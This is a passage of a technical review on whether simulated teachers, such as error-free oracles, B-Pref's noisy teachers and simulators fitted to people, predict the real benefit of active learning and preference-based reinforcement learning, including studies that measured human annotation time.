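Kaufmann and colleagues describe several other human traits that an oracle lacks. Tired people give worse answers, so label quality may fall during a session. In reinforcement learning the agent's behaviour changes during training, so fatigue would mostly affect labels for its later behaviour. Some people save effort by choosing the same option whatever they see. Others misunderstand the task, and collecting more labels from them won't correct the mistake. People can take from seconds to minutes to answer, so learning algorithms have to tolerate delays.

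Disagreement between people may be the hardest of these problems to remove. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of language models in which paid annotators agreed with the researchers on 38% of answers in a sentiment task and 46% in a summary task. The annotators chose among four texts, so guessing would have produced about 25%. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another only 60% of the time. An oracle would have to represent one person's preferences or a compromise that none of them holds.

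Kaufmann and colleagues could say little about how much most of these traits affect reinforcement learning, and they knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue in this setting. Their list therefore helps explain why a gain might shrink, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

They also cite a result that weakens the argument that informative queries must be hard for people. Bıyık and colleagues compared two rules for choosing comparisons and found that the one based on expected information gain led to easier queries. This may be because, by the formula at the start of this section, a query that would make a person guess provides no information, so a learner that accounts for human uncertainty would tend to avoid it. Hard queries may therefore come from assuming a perfect teacher when choosing them, and a developer can correct that assumption.

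### Whether simulation could understate the benefit

Margatina and Aletras lean towards treating simulation as a lower bound on the value of active learning, because random sampling does unusually well on filtered data sets, while real data pools are messier and often contain far more of one class than another. They mention one study in which active learning beat random sampling by the widest margin when the classes were most unequal.

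This argument is about the data and the one from Lang and Baum's experiment is about the teacher, so both could be right. Careful selection may help more in a real pool, while people may answer the selected queries less reliably than stored labels suggest. These effects would work against each other, and the net result could differ between projects.

Margatina and Aletras note that the creators of data sets often collect several labels per example and discard examples on which annotators disagree. This removes many of the examples that people can't label reliably, so a simulated learner can't choose them. In a real project, the learner could choose such examples and might use much of its labeling budget on them.

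Margatina and Aletras give further reasons why simulation might overstate the benefit. Real data change over time, while simulations usually draw their training and test examples from the same period. Data selected by one model may also be poorly suited to training a different model later. They say that whether simulation overstates the benefit probably varies from case to case, but they don't test this by comparing the same methods with stored labels and with live annotators.

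### What practitioners report

In a survey by Romberg and colleagues, practitioners had found active learning effective in only two-thirds of their recent projects, but for 28 of the 33 projects they said they would use it again. Two would not, because they felt it didn't work well enough in practice.

When active learning was less effective than they had hoped, respondents most often blamed a lack of suitable annotation tools (24%), the overhead of setting it up (21%) and poor overall performance (21%). Only 9% said it had failed to reduce their effort. These answers suggest that many of the disappointments came from engineering problems, which are separate from the problem of simulating perfect teachers. Delay seems to be a minor problem, since more than half would accept waiting a day between rounds of annotation.

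But in the survey, the most prominent obstacle to applying active learning was examples that are hard to annotate, followed by working with several annotators. A scripted oracle has neither difficulty. The survey can't show whether active learning made these problems worse, because hard examples and disagreements also turn up when projects choose their examples at random.

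## The case for simulating human mistakes

Some researchers program simulated teachers to make mistakes because they want the advantages of simulation but accept that results from perfect teachers can mislead. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the lack of human-like simulated teachers as an open problem and calls for more studies of how human feedback differs from simulated feedback.

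The assumption behind simulating human mistakes is that a method which copes with simulated mistakes will also cope with people. To check this, researchers would have to test several methods with an error-free simulated teacher (an oracle), with an error-prone one and with people, then see which simulated teacher produces a ranking of the methods closer to the one obtained with people.

### The six teachers in B-Pref

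Lee and colleagues built all of B-Pref's teachers from one procedure. Suppose a segment has H steps, with true rewards r₁ to r_H. The teacher first computes a weighted sum,

D = γ^(H−1) r₁ + … + γ r_(H−1) + r_H

and then puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β D(A)) / [exp(β D(A)) + exp(β D(B))]

A higher β, the rationality parameter, makes the teacher more reliable. A discount γ below 1 makes the teacher give less weight to earlier steps, like a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. All steps count equally at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.9 the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight.

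For each query, the teacher goes through four steps:

1. If the true rewards of both segments add up to less than a skip threshold, it declines to answer.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it calls the segments equal.
3. Otherwise, it draws a preference using the formula.
4. It reverses that preference with probability ε.

The oracle has an infinite β, no discount, no thresholds and no reversals. Each of the other five teachers changes one of these settings, so researchers can see the effect of each kind of mistake separately. The threshold, for teachers that have one, is a tenth of the reward the agent currently earns in an average segment.

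For example, suppose three-step segment A has rewards of 3, 2 and 1, totaling 6, and segment B has rewards of 1, 2 and 2.8, totaling 5.8. If the agent currently averages 5 over three steps, the thresholds are 0.5.

| Teacher | Changed setting | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | A |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 55% |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 90% |
| Skipping | Skip threshold of 0.5 | A, because the totals are well above 0.5 |
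| Equal | Equality threshold of 0.5 | Equal, because the totals differ by 0.2 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | B, because the weighted sums are 5.23 and 5.41 |

The stochastic teacher errs less often as the gap between the segments' total rewards grows, while the mistaken teacher's error rate stays the same. If the totals were 6 and 3, the stochastic teacher would pick the worse segment 5% of the time and the mistaken teacher 10% of the time. The stochastic teacher is therefore closer to the critics' view that people struggle with close calls. But its error rate also depends on the units of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, it would pick A 88% of the time instead of 55%, even though the segments would look the same.

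Lee and colleagues didn't fit β, γ or ε to human answers. They note that no single simulated teacher might match real behaviour exactly, and suggest combining several kinds of mistake.

### Scores with imperfect teachers

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most of them. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle and from the skipping and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic ones, so wrong answers hurt performance more than missing or neutral ones.

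On Quadruped, a task with a four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. This may be because the oracle always picks a winner, however small the difference, which trains the reward model to separate segments that are nearly the same.

Also on Quadruped, choosing the queries about which the reward model was least certain worked better than choosing at random, even though the equal teacher called more of the uncertain pairs equal. This is some evidence against the worry that hard queries waste the teacher's time. But "equal" is an accurate answer when two clips are about equally good, and a person who can't tell them apart may guess instead.

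### How RIME filters suspect labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds on PEBBLE to learn from comparisons when some answers are wrong. It uses the reward model to check the teacher's answers. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so if a partly trained model gives an answer a very low probability, that answer may be a mistake.

RIME measures improbability by the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the answer's predicted probability. Suppose the loss on correct answers is never more than ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer to the same query. So the loss on a wrong answer is at least

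−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.5, for example, correct answers get a probability of at least 61%, wrong ones get at most 39%, and the loss on a wrong answer is at least 0.93. RIME can't know which answers are correct, so it takes ρ from the largest loss among the answers it trusted at the previous update. It then treats each answer in one of three ways:

- If the loss is below the threshold, RIME trains on the answer.
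- If the loss is above about 6.9, meaning that the model gave the answer less than one chance in 1,000, RIME reverses the answer and trains on the result.
- If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the answer out.

Correct answers about unfamiliar behaviour can also differ sharply from the reward model's predictions, so RIME adds a margin to the threshold and shrinks that margin during training. The filter also needs a sensible reward model from the start, so before making any queries, RIME trains the reward model to predict how novel each situation is, since novelty is what the agent is rewarded for during its initial exploration.

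### Rankings that change with the teacher

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and with SURF, RUNE and MRN, three later methods that build on PEBBLE to learn more from each label. They used the mistaken teacher on six tasks, with five error rates of up to 30%. Averaged over the error rates, SURF, RUNE and MRN all did worse than PEBBLE on every task. RIME did best on five tasks and about equalled PEBBLE on the sixth. In pressing a button with a robot arm, RIME succeeded 86% of the time on average, PEBBLE 50%, and the other three between 27% and 43%.

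This is a strong argument for simulating mistakes. SURF, RUNE and MRN were designed to save labels, and some matched or beat PEBBLE when errors were rare. A developer who tested only with an oracle could easily have chosen one of them over PEBBLE.

Whether a method looks reliable depends on the simulated error rate. With 10,000 labels, agents trained with PEBBLE pressed the button in 93% of attempts when 10% of the answers were wrong, but in only 22% when 20% were wrong. RIME agents still succeeded in 92% of attempts at the 20% error rate, but in only 39% when 30% of the answers were wrong. Doubling the number of labels raised that to 80%, so coping with more errors took more feedback. In the Atari and MENTOR experiments, people's answers differed from the scripted ones in roughly 5% to 20% of cases. At error rates within that range, PEBBLE could either succeed or fail in most attempts at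 this task.

Cheng and colleagues also tested three of the methods with four other B-Pref teachers. On Walker, a two-legged walking task, the order was the same with every teacher, and on the button task nearly every run succeeded. The order did change on Quadruped (scored by total reward) and Hammer (scored by percentage of successes):

| Task and method | Oracle | Equal | Skipping | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
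| Quadruped, PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Quadruped, MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| Quadruped, RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 | 688 |
| Hammer, PEBBLE | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 |
| Hammer, MRN | 67 | 44 | 52 | 42 |
| Hammer, RIME | 56 | 54 | 55 | 71 |

MRN came first with the oracle on both tasks and last with each of the other teachers. This is limited evidence, because each figure averages only five runs and the runs varied widely. MRN's 30-point lead over PEBBLE on Hammer is barely larger than its standard error. The results with the mistaken teacher are more convincing, since they average ten runs at each error rate and show the same pattern on all six tasks.

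### Five students teach a backflip

Cheng and colleagues then tested RIME and PEBBLE with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students had to teach the one-legged Hopper to do backflips and were told only that goal. Each method was limited to 100 queries. The researchers ran both methods at once and shuffled their clips together, so the students couldn't tell which method a query came from. RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE, and the Hopper trained with it learned to do several backflips in a row.

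RIME's advantage therefore holds up at the second level, at least on this task. Its retained gain is unknown because there were no runs with a scripted teacher for comparison. SURF, RUNE and MRN were not tested with people, so we don't know whether they would also have done worse than PEBBLE with human teachers.

The students' answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward function in nearly 40% of cases. In simulation, RIME failed on a running task when 40% of the answers were wrong and on Walker when 45% were wrong, even with ten times as many labels. But it succeeded with the students' answers after only 100 queries.

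The backflip may be an easier task. The students' "errors" may also have been less harmful than random reversals. The students may have disagreed with the reward function mostly about clips that were almost equally good, or had a different but sensible idea of a backflip. Cheng and colleagues say that researchers need to study further how human errors differ from B-Pref's.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

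The mistaken teacher is equally likely to get any query wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this fixed error rate with a function N(A, B), which gives the probability of a wrong answer for a particular pair of segments. They tried several versions:

- **Similarity:** the teacher makes more mistakes when the segments are alike. The researchers measured likeness either directly from the recorded states and actions or after a neural network had compressed them.
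- **Magnitude:** mistakes depend on how much the segments differ in some feature, such as the torques at the robot's joints.
- **Uncertainty:** the teacher gets a pair wrong when the reward model predicts nearly equal totals for its two segments.
- **Hybrid:** mistakes depend on uncertainty together with similarity or magnitude.
- **Adversarial:** the teacher makes the mistakes that RIME's filter is least likely to catch.

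Li and colleagues compared each version with random reversals at the same overall error rate, so only the placement of the mistakes differed. They tested RIME with eight versions on three walking and running tasks, for 24 comparisons at each error rate. When 10% of answers were wrong, RIME scored lower with Li and colleagues' version than with random reversals in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The count was 11 at an error rate of 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%.

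Mistakes on uncertain pairs could be especially harmful. On HalfCheetah, with 30% of answers wrong, these mistakes reduced RIME's average score from 473 to 182. This supports the concern that a learner will do worse if people wrongly answer the queries most useful to it. However, the simulated teacher gets all of the most uncertain pairs wrong, whereas a person who was guessing would be right about half the time. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the damage.

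Mistakes between similar segments were sometimes less harmful than random ones. With 40% of answers wrong on Walker, RIME averaged 360 when the mistakes fell on similar segments and 120 when they fell at random. Li and colleagues note that similar segments usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them distorts the reward model less. They saw a similar effect when a language model that can read images acted as the teacher for a pole-balancing task. It got 46% of comparisons wrong, mostly on similar images, but the agent still learned far better than it did with random errors at the same rate. This may also help explain how RIME learned from the students. On Quadruped, however, mistakes on similar segments did more harm than random ones at every error rate.

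The ranking of methods also changed. Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, and at least one of the other three beat RIME in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RUNE, which had lost to PEBBLE on every task in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, was often the most stable. SURF was often the worst, perhaps because it adds its reward model's own predictions to the training labels and so can multiply the teacher's mistakes.

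The new kinds of error don't explain all of this. With 30% random reversals and 1,000 labels on Walker, RIME averaged 741 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments but only 363 in Li and colleagues', where PEBBLE averaged 535. So RIME lost its lead on that task even with the kind of error it was designed for. Chance could account for some of the discrepancy, since each average covers only five runs.

Li and colleagues didn't test any of the methods with people, and they leave how often non-experts make these kinds of mistake to future user studies. Until those studies are done, a developer who wants a realistic simulated teacher has to choose among several plausible error models, and different methods do best under different models.

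### Simulating other kinds of feedback

People can teach an agent in other ways than by comparing clips. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, used known reward functions and trained expert agents to simulate six kinds of feedback:

- **Ratings:** a score from 1 to 10, depending on where a segment's reward falls in the overall range.
- **Comparisons:** a preference between two segments, leaving out pairs with very similar rewards.
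- **Demonstrations:** a segment of an expert agent's behaviour.
- **Corrections:** a weaker agent's segment together with a better one that an expert produced from the same starting point.
- **Descriptions:** the average reward for a cluster of similar situations and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences:** a preference between two such clusters.

One study simulated mistakes in comparisons by adding random noise to the underlying rewards, so the teacher mostly went wrong when two segments had similar rewards. For demonstrations, it slightly altered the expert's recorded states and actions.

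Across ten environments, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results when the feedback was perfect. Descriptions also withstood noise well on HalfCheetah. But these are probably the least realistic kinds of feedback. A program can calculate the average reward of a cluster exactly, while a person would have to understand what the cluster contains and score it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect. They also gave the learner 10,000 items of each kind, although a demonstration may take a person much longer than a rating.

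No people took part in these experiments. Metz and colleagues encourage studies with people to find suitable noise levels for each kind of feedback, and they expect simulations fitted to the results to be more realistic.

### Simulators fitted to people

Researchers in other areas have measured people first and then built the simulator to match. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2014) asked in *Anytime Active Learning* whether annotators could save time by labelling a document after reading only its opening words. Five people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and three people judged whether online posts were about cars or aviation. Both groups could also answer "I don't know".

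| Words shown | Reviews, seconds | Reviews, "don't know" | Posts, seconds | Posts, "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 53% | 5.2 | 50% |
| 25 | 8.2 | 33% | 6.5 | 38% |
| 50 | 10.9 | 24% | 7.6 | 42% |
| 75 | 15.9 | 12% | 9.1 | 22% |
| 100 | 16.7 | 13% | 10.3 | 13% |

The simulated annotator was a classifier trained on a separate set of labelled documents. If its confidence on an excerpt fell below a cut-off, it returned "I don't know". Otherwise it returned the document's stored label. The researchers adjusted the classifier and the cut-off until its rate of "I don't know" answers at each excerpt length closely matched people's. They counted each query as taking the average time that people had taken for an excerpt of that length.

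In the simulation, an hour spent on 25-word excerpts of film reviews trained a better classifier than an hour spent on 100-word excerpts. The classifiers scored 0.792 and 0.752, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is because, according to the measurements, a person can read about 440 short excerpts in an hour and label two-thirds of them, which gives about 290 labels, but can read only about 215 long ones and label about 190. For the posts, 50 words worked best. With invented times and refusal rates instead of measured ones, the best length could have been quite different.

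However, a fitted simulator depends on the quality of its measurements. Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues timed people on randomly chosen documents, but some of the strategies they simulated pick documents that the classifier is unsure about, which people might read more slowly or refuse to label more often. The simulated annotator also never gives a wrong label, because refusals had seemed more common than errors in the user study. That study had only three participants, and they said "I don't know" more often after reading 50 words of a post than after 25, probably by chance. The researchers didn't test with people whether the recommended excerpts would train a better classifier in an hour.

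Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, simulated people who advise an agent on what to do next. They could set how accurate, knowledgeable and available these simulated users were. Accuracy matters a great deal because their method saves human effort by storing and reusing advice, which also repeats any bad advice. The agent therefore relies on stored advice less and less as it learns. Accuracy and availability are fairly easy to measure in people, so researchers could fit a simulator like this one to those measurements. They would still have to check with real advisers that the saving holds up.

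The largest fitted simulator is for interactive image segmentation, in which a user clicks on an object in a picture, a program outlines it, and the user clicks again to correct the outline. Developers usually simulate the user with a simple rule that clicks in the middle of the largest remaining error. For *RClicks*, Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024) collected 475,544 clicks from people using computers and phones, then trained a neural network to predict where people would click, given the picture, the object and the part of the outline that was wrong.

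Antonov and colleagues compared the network's clicks with real ones on images not used in training. A statistical test found no significant difference in 55% of cases. For three simpler models, one based on random points within the target area, one on distance from its edge and one on what catches the eye, the figure was only 10% to 14%. They conclude that the usual rule may overstate how well segmentation programs work in practice, and that most programs are sensitive to exactly where the user clicks.

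Antonov and colleagues also tested segmentation programs on people's real first clicks, so part of their evidence doesn't depend on the simulator. Later clicks are harder to use this way because people place them to correct a particular program's mistakes. The researchers collected these later clicks using outlines from three existing programs, and a new program might make different mistakes, which people might correct differently.

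## Whether savings in labels are savings in time

Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues timed people only on randomly chosen documents. Other researchers have also timed people on examples that a learner chose. The learner's choices tend to take longer to label, in one study almost three times as long, and this offsets some or all of the time saved by labeling fewer examples. Most of these studies are about entity recognition or similar tasks, in which some sentences take far more work than others.

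### Why learners choose long sentences

A common form of uncertainty sampling ranks sentences by how likely the model thinks it is to get them wrong. Tomanek and Hahn, in *Annotation Time Stamps*, use the formula

u(x) = 1 − P(y* | x)

where x is a sentence, y* is the model's best guess at the labels of all its words, and P is the probability that the model gives to that guess. The guess is right only if every word in it is right, so each extra word tends to raise the score. Suppose a model is 98% sure of each word and treats the words as independent. It gives its guess for an 11-word sentence a probability of 0.98¹¹, or 0.80, and its guess for a 27-word sentence a probability of 0.98²⁷, or 0.58. The uncertainty scores are 0.20 and 0.42, so the learner picks the longer sentence, although it is just as sure of every word there.

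Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok (2012), in *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop*, simulated several selection rules, and all but one favoured long sentences. They think sentences containing several names, and several mistakes by the model, get the lowest probabilities. Correcting for length doesn't fully remove the preference for longer text. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, averaged the uncertainty over all the units in a clause, and their learner still preferred longer clauses.

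The size of the gain therefore depends on what researchers count. Baldridge and Palmer worked on Uspanteko, a Mayan language, and trained a model to label morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. They averaged each method's accuracy over its learning curve and calculated

error reduction = (A − B) / (100 − B)

where A is the method's average accuracy in per cent and B is the baseline's. If random sampling averages 70% and a new method averages 73%, for example, the new method removes 10% of the errors. In their simulation, uncertainty sampling removed 7.86% of random sampling's errors when they counted clauses, but only 4.55% when they counted morphemes. Changing the unit took away 42% of the gain before any person had labelled anything.

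They also simulated part-of-speech tagging in four European languages, counting words. Uncertainty sampling led to 2.48% fewer errors than random sampling in Danish, 2.20% fewer in Dutch and 1.56% fewer in English. In Swedish it did slightly worse.

Counting words or morphemes corrects for length but not for difficulty. If the chosen words take longer to label than other words, even these smaller gains overstate the time saved.

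### An expert and a beginner

Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008) timed annotators on several tasks for *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*. According to Baldridge and Palmer's summary, the time a label takes varies with the example and the annotator, so no fixed time per label can be right. Baldridge and Palmer add that it also depends on when the label is requested. An unusual clause probably takes longer near the start of a project than after the annotator has seen hundreds of others.

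So they timed people while active learning was running. They recruited two linguists with long field experience. One was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The other had never worked on Uspanteko and used a dictionary. The system chose clauses in text order, at random or by uncertainty. Both linguists labelled clauses under each method, with and without label suggestions from the model.

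Each annotator therefore worked under six conditions. In each of 56 rounds, an annotator labelled ten clauses for every condition. This arrangement spread the speed gained from practice about evenly over the conditions.

Measured by time, the expert did best with uncertainty sampling and gained little from suggestions, while the beginner did best with random sampling and suggestions. So active learning kept its advantage over random sampling for only one of the two annotators. The beginner may have lost time looking up the unusual words that active learning selected, but with only one person at each level of expertise, the difference could also reflect the individuals rather than their expertise.

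Counting morphemes was again misleading. It showed larger savings than measuring time did, and it made the beginner's best condition look better than the expert's, although the expert's was clearly better when measured by time.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Labelling clauses in order without suggestions, as most language-documentation projects do, was by far the worst method for both annotators. In the simulations, much of the improvement over this practice came from randomizing the order. For Dutch, random sampling removed 21.95% of the errors that sequential labelling made, and uncertainty sampling removed 23.68%. When a study compares active learning only with sequential labelling, as the simulation in *Rule Writing or Annotation* did, the gain it reports may be one that random sampling would also have produced.

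### A saving that shrank

Tomanek and Hahn measured how much of a saving in text is also a saving in time. Two linguistics students marked the names of people, places and organisations in news reports about plane crashes. The software showed them the 3,113 sentences one at a time in shuffled order and timed each answer. Tomanek and Hahn then simulated active learning and random sampling 20 times each, counting for each sentence the time that one of the students had spent on it.

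| To reach an F1 score of 89% | Random sampling | Active learning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation marks | 60,015 | 32,513 | 46% |
| Seconds | About 13,000 | 8,728 | 33% |

About 72% of the saving remained when it was measured in seconds instead of words. The figures imply that the student spent 0.22 seconds per word on random text and 0.27 on chosen text, so chosen text took about a quarter longer per word to label.

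Both savings come from simulations with stored labels and only the times are human, so this is not quite a retained gain. The times seem reliable, since neither student became faster or slower at labelling sentences over time. But the students used keyboard shortcuts that the researchers had designed to remove the time normally spent operating the software. In an ordinary annotation tool, each marked name would take extra seconds, so the time saving would have been smaller if the chosen sentences contained more names than the random ones, as in other studies.

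### A saving that vanished

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, considered adding active learning to its annotation software. When Clancy and colleagues tested active learning there, its advantage disappeared.

They started with simulations of entity recognition, running each one 100 times and continuing each run until the learner had 2,500 sentences. Active learning had a consistently large lead over random sampling when they counted sentences. When they counted words instead, least confidence, the rule given by the formula above, only matched random sampling at first and beat it after several thousand words.

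Clancy and colleagues then timed eight coworkers, some of them experts and some beginners, as they corrected a model's mistakes in marking names in text. The number of corrections predicted the time better than the number of words did, and both did better than assuming a constant time per sentence. When the researchers went back to the simulations and counted the corrections each sentence would need, least confidence did worse than random sampling, and another rule, margin sampling, was indistinguishable from random sampling.

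Tomanek and Hahn reported that active learning reduced annotation time by 33% for three kinds of name. Two years later, Clancy and colleagues left active learning out of their software and wrote that no published work suggested it saved annotation time for their kind of task, although their task involved the same three kinds of name.

The MITRE result is weaker than it looks, because none of the eight participants worked on sentences that active learning had selected. The conclusion depends on corrections being a fair substitute for time, but a sentence that the model has already marked correctly needs no corrections and still takes time to read. Random sampling supplies many such sentences, so counting only corrections favours it, just as counting only sentences favours active learning.

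The two studies may have reached different results partly because Tomanek and Hahn's students marked names from scratch, whereas MITRE's participants corrected a model's output. Checking easy sentences takes little time when a model has already labeled them, so a learner saves less by skipping them. Baldridge and Palmer's beginner did best with a random order and suggested labels, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

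MITRE's experiment with people also showed a drawback of asking about sentences one at a time. Each participant spent 35 minutes correcting whole documents and 35 minutes correcting separate sentences. In simulation, separate sentences had trained a better model for the same number of words, because they are more varied than consecutive ones. Per minute of participants' time, however, whole documents were slightly more efficient. The difference was statistically significant, but Clancy and colleagues warn that their measurements were not independent, so the test may have overstated its significance. Even so, the expected advantage of separate sentences did not appear.

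Smaller queries seem to have the same drawback. Tomanek and Hahn's students also labelled single noun phrases, which averaged three words, compared with 25 for sentences. In one typical block of phrases, a student averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase, or roughly 0.46 seconds per word, about twice the time per word for random sentences. People may have to read some of the surrounding text before they can label a phrase, so querying short phrases avoids long sentences but repeats that reading with each query. Ringger (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, accordingly fitted separate cost models for labelling a sentence at a time and a word at a time.

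### Two nurses and two methods

*An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017) compared a simulated gain with results from live annotation on the same data. The task was to mark medical problems, treatments and laboratory tests in hospital notes.

Their new method, CAUSE, addresses a weakness of uncertainty sampling. The most uncertain sentences in a batch are often near-copies of one another, such as a series of prescriptions that differ only in the drug and the dose. Labelling one of them may teach the model most of what it could learn from all of them. CAUSE works in three steps:

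1. It sorts all the sentences into clusters on similar topics.
2. It ranks the clusters by the average uncertainty of their sentences.
3. It takes the most uncertain sentence from each of the top clusters.

Chen and colleagues simulated two hours of work by assuming a person reads one word per second, which gives 7,200 words. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve, on a scale where 1 means an F1 score of 0.75 throughout. CAUSE scored 0.839, random sampling 0.812 and plain uncertainty sampling 0.782.

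This simulation had already revealed a problem with plain uncertainty sampling, the method behind many reported savings in sentences. When Chen and colleagues counted words instead, the method did worse than random sampling for most of the run and only caught up at the end. A developer can make this check with any data set without paying annotators.

Two nurses then used random sampling and CAUSE for two hours each. The software retrained the model in the background, so the nurses never had to wait for the next sentence.

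| Nurse and method | Sentences labelled | Words per sentence | Entities per sentence | Seconds per sentence | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse, random | 655 | 12 | 1.4 | 11 | 0.812 |
| First nurse, CAUSE | 232 | 27 | 4.0 | 31 | 0.783 |
| Second nurse, random | 651 | 11 | 1.4 | 11 | 0.820 |
| Second nurse, CAUSE | 240 | 27 | 4.0 | 30 | 0.831 |

CAUSE did worse than random sampling with the first nurse and better with the second. The same was true of the models at the end of the two hours. With the first nurse, CAUSE reached an F1 score of 0.666 and random sampling 0.680. With the second, CAUSE reached 0.691 and random sampling 0.682.

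A sentence chosen by CAUSE took 2.7 to 2.8 times as long as a random one, so CAUSE would have to reduce the number of sentences by about 64% to break even on time.

Most of the extra time came from the length of the sentences, which the simulation had taken into account. But the nurses also read the sentences CAUSE chose more slowly, at 53 to 54 words a minute, compared with 62 to 68 for random sampling. The simulation had assumed 7,200 words for each method. The first nurse actually got through 8,023 words with random sampling and 6,333 with CAUSE, and the second got through 7,325 and 6,455. The gap was wider for the first nurse, with whom CAUSE lost to random sampling.

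Labelling time seems to have depended mainly on the number of entities to mark. Both nurses marked between 7.3 and 7.9 entities a minute with either method, although the number of sentences they labelled per minute varied almost threefold. This agrees with MITRE's finding that the number of corrections predicts time better than length does.

CAUSE led random sampling by 0.027 in the simulation, trailed it by 0.029 with the first nurse and led it by 0.011 with the second. As fractions of the simulated lead, the retained gains are about −1.1 and 0.4, which average about −0.3. The simulated curve is plotted against words and the nurses' curves against minutes, so these ratios measure how much of the gain survived once real reading speeds replaced the assumed one. They also include the effect of any labelling mistakes the nurses made. Neither ratio is precise, since there was only one run per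 nurse and method, and the difference between the nurses is larger than the simulated gain.

The order of the sessions is another reason to doubt the result. Both nurses practised with random sampling, used it for the main test the next week, and switched to CAUSE the week after, so CAUSE would have benefited if they were still getting faster. The second nurse marked 7% more entities per minute in the CAUSE week than in the random week, while the first marked 2% fewer, and CAUSE beat random sampling only with the nurse who sped up. The speed-up may reflect practice, or CAUSE may have supplied sentences with more entities. Chen and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by having one nurse start with CAUSE, or by mixing the methods within each session as Baldridge and Palmer did.

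Chen and colleagues conclude that the extra time largely offset the extra information in the chosen sentences. They point out that CAUSE did not account for time when it selected the sentences, and they planned to use the recorded times to build a version that did.

### Choosing by value per second

A cost-aware learner predicts how long each query will take and looks for the most useful query per second. In its simplest form, it picks the example with the highest value of

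u(x) / c(x)

where u(x) is the uncertainty score and c(x) is the predicted time. Take the 11-word and 27-word sentences from the earlier example, with scores of 0.20 and 0.42, and suppose that they take 11 and 30 seconds, about as long as the nurses' random and chosen sentences. The shorter sentence is worth 0.018 per second and the longer one 0.014, so the ranking reverses.

Settles, Craven and Friedland tried this kind of selection in their 2008 study. According to Clancy and colleagues, the learner that accounted for labelling time did worse than random sampling on a sequence-labelling task when it used predicted times. It beat random sampling only when it used the true times, which are not available in advance. Settles and colleagues attributed the failure to the difficulty of predicting how long new material would take to label.

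The clinical project had more success. Chen's 2015 doctoral dissertation, *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, describes methods that combine uncertainty, representativeness and estimated annotation time. In simulation, the new method reached an F1 score of 0.70 in 33.3% less estimated time than random sampling. It also outperformed random sampling in the user study, where the largest saving reported for any user was 26.5% of real annotation time. That gives a retained gain of 0.80, which is an upper figure and not an average. Both figures are savings in time against the same baseline, so the comparison is fairer than the one between CAUSE's simulated and human scores.

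Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*, developed the idea into a method called Cost-CAUSE. It uses features of each sentence's words and grammatical structure to estimate how long the sentence will take to annotate, then builds this estimate into CAUSE's selection rule. The learner can use these features because they are all available before anyone reads the sentence.

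In a user study, Cost-CAUSE cut annotation time by 20.5% to 30.2% compared with random sampling. If random sampling takes two hours to reach some level of performance, Cost-CAUSE would reach it in 84 to 95 minutes. This is the clearest evidence in the clinical work for the fourth level of holding up, a saving in time with real people. The results also varied much less than in 2017, when CAUSE helped one of the two nurses and hindered the other.

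Wei and colleagues still found that annotators' accuracy, tiredness, and physical and mental condition noticeably affected the results. A cost model based only on the sentence can't account for any of these.

### How well a learner must predict time

Clancy and colleagues doubted that cost-aware selection would work, so they didn't build a cost-aware learner. Their best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the times their eight participants took. They considered this an upper limit because the model used some information, such as the number of changes a participant made, that is available only after the work is done. Settles, Craven and Friedland had achieved 0.85 with information available in advance, and that had not been enough to save time.

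The data gave good reasons to doubt that a model could predict annotation time from the text. Which sentences were slow varied by participant, and a few took extremely long. Stray mouse clicks could also add time that no model could predict from the text. One participant reported that such a click could create or change a marking, and that fixing this could take more work than annotating from scratch.

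Annotation times were not much easier to predict for clinical text. *Clinical text annotation* timed nine users and fitted a linear model that explained 61% of the variation in their times (a correlation of about 0.78). Yet Wei and colleagues' method saved at least a fifth of the time on a clinical task, which suggests that accurately predicting the time for each sentence matters less than Clancy and colleagues thought.

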